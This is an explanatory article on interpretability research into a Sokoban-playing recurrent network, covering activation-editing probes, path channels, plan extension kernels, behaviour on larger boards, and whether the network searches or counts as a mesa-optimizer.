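Suppose there are only two activations, $h = (3, -1)$, with weights $p = (1, 2)$. The output is $3 - 2 = 1$, so it has to rise by 5 to reach $\alpha = 6$. Since $\lVert p \rVert^2$ is also 5, the formula adds $p$ once. The new activations are $(4, 1)$, and the output is $4 + 2 = 6$. Changing only the first activation would also work, but it would have to rise by 5, while the formula's change has a length of about 2.2. If the output is already above $\alpha$, the formula changes nothing. The team needed this adjustment because adding a fixed multiple of $p$ made the network move at random.

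In the 2025 version of the paper, edits with the box-direction probe succeeded 49.3% of the time on average and 82.5% in the best case, up from 43.7% and 77.8% in October 2024. Edits with the agent-direction probe succeeded only 7.1% of the time on average and 20.7% in the best case.

The average covers all three directions that the box did not take. The best case counts a position as a success if the edit works for any of the three. The team added this measure because the network does not make a push that would leave a box against a wall with no way to reach a target, even when the activations are edited to produce it. Another part of the network may be suppressing pushes that trap a box, or unedited copies of the plan elsewhere may outweigh the edited one.

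The best case is a lenient measure because it allows three tries. If success means only that the next move matches the edited direction, a network moving at random would score 25% on average and 58% in the best case. The box-direction probe scores above both figures, but the agent-direction probe scores well below them, presumably because the network usually kept to its original move.

Tests on handmade levels suggest why the two probes differ so much. When the player had two equally good routes, the team used the agent-direction probe to make it commit to one. When the box had two equally good routes, only the box-direction probe worked. The network seems to work out the player's moves from the plan for the boxes, and to rely on the agent directions only where that plan leaves the choice open. In an almost empty level, the team used the box-direction probe to impose a winding route. The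 network followed it for the four steps on which they edited the activations, then switched to a route with fewer turns.

To test whether edits could control a whole level, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short and a long route, then edited their agent's activations to discourage the short one and encourage the first step of the long one. Edits to the last layer made the player walk the long way in 98.8% of levels and push a box the long way in 80.6%. With random vectors of similar size, the figures were 27.8% and 4.1%. Together with FAR.AI's results, this is good evidence that both networks act on the plans the probes detect.

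### Playing on larger boards

Only the final layers limit the network to 10×10 boards. Taufeeque and colleagues found four channels, one for each direction, that represent the next move in the last recurrent layer. They replaced the final layers with simple next-move probes on every square and combined the results, mostly by averaging over the board. This readout has about 135 parameters instead of 820,000. Its moves matched those of the original layers between 78% and 83% of the time, depending on the version of the paper.

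The modified network solved 64 of 484 human-designed levels with both sides longer than ten squares (59 of 480 in the October version). It also failed most of the levels that fit within 10×10, solving 180 of 482, so size was not the only difficulty. Many of these levels are hard for people too. The network did best on collections for beginners, including one for children.

For most collections, two to four thinking steps gave some benefit and more gave none. One exception was a level that the network solved with 128 steps but not with 64, the next lower number the team tried. The network solved another level with up to 16 steps but failed with 32 or more.

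The team also designed levels in which the player must push boxes through a series of zig-zag lanes. The network solved these up to 15×15 but failed from 16×16 onwards. On the larger levels, it pushed the boxes through some of the lanes but didn't find the rest of the route.

### What the team released

*Trained learned planners* (Garriga-Alonso, Taufeeque and Gleave, 2024), the page that accompanies the models, provides the probes and the weights of DRC(3,3), DRC(1,1) and the ResNet. The *learned-planner* repository also holds checkpoints from five DRC(3,3) training runs, under a licence that allows others to reuse and modify them. The training code and the optimal solutions computed with A\* are also public.

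The release includes sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that re-express activations as a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers use them hoping that each feature will have a clear meaning. They didn't help here because the network's own channels already had clear meanings. At predicting the next move, single channels had F1 scores 5.9 points higher on average than the autoencoders' features.

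Garriga-Alonso and colleagues call the network a "model organism", by analogy with the fruit flies and mice that biologists find convenient to study. The network has about a hundredth as many parameters as GPT-2 small, a language model whose internals researchers often study, yet its behaviour is complex enough to be interesting. Its goal and actions are also easy to observe, whereas it is hard to say what a language model's goals are.

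### Path channels

In FAR.AI's next study of the released network, *Interpreting learned search*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) inspected each of the 96 channels of the hidden state and the weights that connect them. A revised version appeared at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, as *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*.

The team classed 59 of the channels as path channels. In a simple path channel, a high activation on a square means that a box there will move in the channel's direction, such as down. Other path channels represent the player's moves or combine several directions. Short-term channels cover roughly the next ten moves, and long-term channels cover moves about ten to fifty steps ahead, so the network can store two plans for the same square. If one box has to cross the square to the right and another has to go down from it later, a long-term channel stores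 the later push. Once the first box has passed, the network transfers the later push to a short-term channel.

The network builds a route in several stages:

- **Starting:** The encoder activates a few squares leading away from each box and a few leading towards each target.
- **Extending:** Small sets of convolution weights, called plan extension kernels, lengthen these pieces forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. The weights for going straight are larger than those for turning, so a route mostly turns only when it can't continue straight.
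- **Pruning:** Walls and other obstacles produce negative activations. The same kernels pass these back along the route, which weakens it and lets another branch grow.
- **Selecting:** Short-term channels for different directions suppress each other on the same square, so the strongest direction wins. The team calls this "winner-takes-all".

The team tested the pruning step by making the negative activations at a wall positive. In one level, the network then planned a route through the wall. When they removed the weights that let the down and right channels suppress each other, two competing routes for a box both stayed active.

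To find out where the network stores its long-term plan, the team erased older information from one group of channels at a time. They replaced the group's state with one the network had computed from the previous picture alone, starting with an empty memory. This cut the solve rate by 57.6% when done to the path channels and by 10.5% when done to the other 37 channels. These are relative drops, which would lower the usual 76.6% on medium levels to about 32% and 69%. Erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still cut the rate by 41.3%, so group size doesn't explain the difference.

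The team also edited the channels directly and compared the results with the best-case scores of the earlier probes:

| What the team edited | Box moves | Agent moves |
|---|---|---|
| Path channels | 86.3% | 53.2% |
| Activations found by the probes | 82.5% | 20.7% |

The channels are clearly better than the probe for agent moves, but may be no better for box moves, where the margins of error overlap. The agent channels still score lower than the box channels. The team suggests this is because the agent channels matter only when the player isn't pushing a box, and the test included positions where it was.

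The mechanism also explains the failures on zig-zag levels. Activations fade as a route gets longer, and the network had learned weights just strong enough for a 10×10 board. Multiplying the weights that update the hidden state by 1.2 let the network solve zig-zag levels up to 25×25. This fix follows from the explanation, so its success is strong evidence for it. On a 40×40 level, however, a factor of 1.4 made the activations chaotic and left the plan stuck in a loop.

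The team also found path channels and extension kernels in the four other released DRC(3,3) networks, and the winner-takes-all pattern in most of them, so the structure is not an accident of one training run. In the main network, the winner-takes-all pattern was in place after 19 million training steps, before the benefit from thinking steps had fully emerged.

### Why extra steps help

A plan extension kernel can lengthen a route by only one square per layer update, so a route can grow by at most three squares per tick. In practice, routes grow more slowly. On a 20×20 level, they reached 7 to 10 squares from the box and the target within the first four steps. If a branch hits a wall, the negative activation also has to travel back before another branch can take over. Thinking steps and pacing both give the network more ticks to extend and revise routes while the boxes stay in place.

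This would explain why levels with long solutions need more thinking steps, and why the benefit soon levels off on small boards. Once the pieces from a box and a target have met, extending them further doesn't help. It also makes it plausible again that the network needs time for signals to cross the board, because pooling can't extend a route from one square to the next.

The account is incomplete on the hardest part of Sokoban. It explains how the network finds a route for a box, but the team says it can't yet explain how the network decides when to switch between boxes. Many of the gains from thinking time seem to come from placing the boxes in a better order. Finding better routes may help the network choose that order, for instance by revealing that one box would block another, but nobody has traced how this happens. The team also hasn't labeled 21 of the channels.

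### Does the network search?

Early in FAR.AI's project, the speaker in the talk *Understanding Planning in Neural Networks* expected search to involve candidate plans inside the network, each with an evaluation that a probe could read. The replication was still under way at the time.

By October 2024, the team had found plans in the network but no sign that it gave different plans separate values. They could read its estimate of future reward from its activations, but the estimate probably came from counting the squares the player still had to cross. In one level, the box-direction probe showed one route for a box and later another, but the team never found two plans present at the same time. They wrote that the probes gave "very little evidence in favor of *search*". The same paper's strong claim of search therefore rested mainly on behaviour, such as the benefit from thinking time. In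 May 2025, the team tentatively reported a lack of explicit search instead.

The work on channels changed this account. In a level where a box has two equally good routes, the channels show both during the first step, and one prevails during the next. The probe may have hidden such cases because it gives only one direction per square. *Interpreting learned search* describes the process as bidirectional search, which works forwards from the start and backwards from the goal until the two meet. Bush and colleagues had already seen a resemblance to bidirectional search in their own agent. The FAR.AI team thinks the strength of a path channel's activation acts like a value function, a measure of how good a plan is.

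One experiment shows how limited that measure is. The team gave the network two partly built routes for the same box, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each with two squares left. The network chose the longer route because it reached the target with a stronger activation. When the longer route had three squares left and the shorter one still had two, the network chose the shorter one. It usually chooses short routes only because they tend to connect first.

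Much of the disagreement is therefore about definitions. The network has competing routes, and one wins, but FAR.AI's definition of search also requires the network to evaluate their predicted outcomes. It meets that requirement if a signal that weakens at walls and strengthens on reaching a target counts as an evaluation. The network doesn't predict the whole board after each plan, as a conventional search program would, and it handles each box separately. The ICLR abstract describes a "bidirectional planning-like algorithm", which fits the evidence better than the October claim of search or the denial in May.

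The evidence for competing routes concerns one box at a time. Whether the network also compares complete plans for all four boxes, including the order in which to place them, is a factual question that no definition can settle.

### The mesa-optimizer claim

Evan Hubinger and colleagues introduced the term "mesa-optimizer" in 2019 for any trained network that itself optimizes for a goal. Taufeeque and colleagues called the Sokoban network a mesa-optimizer when they announced its release in July 2024, before they had published any evidence about its internal plans.

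*Interpreting learned search* bases the claim on the mechanism. It says the work "answers agentic mesa-optimizer existence in the affirmative", citing the planning process and the learned value function. It also identifies a difference between the network's goal and the training reward. Training penalized every step, but the strength of a path channel does not reflect the route's length. The team considers this difference benign. Their ICLR slides, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, still call the network a "concrete example of a mesa-optimizer", but say only that they can identify "sort of a value function".

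The earlier FAR.AI post *a recurrent cnn finds maze paths by filling dead ends* describes a network that solves mazes by blocking off dead ends until only the correct path is left. The post calls the network "technically a learned optimizer", but of little use for studying more capable ones because it can pursue so few goals. The Sokoban network is more complex, since it has to choose between routes and change them as the boxes move. But in the mechanism the team describes, the weights that start routes at boxes and targets largely fix its goal too. Calling it a mesa-optimizer is reasonable if choosing routes to a fixed kind of goal is enough. A stricter definition might require the network to represent its goal separately from its method of reaching it, and the path channels don't do this.
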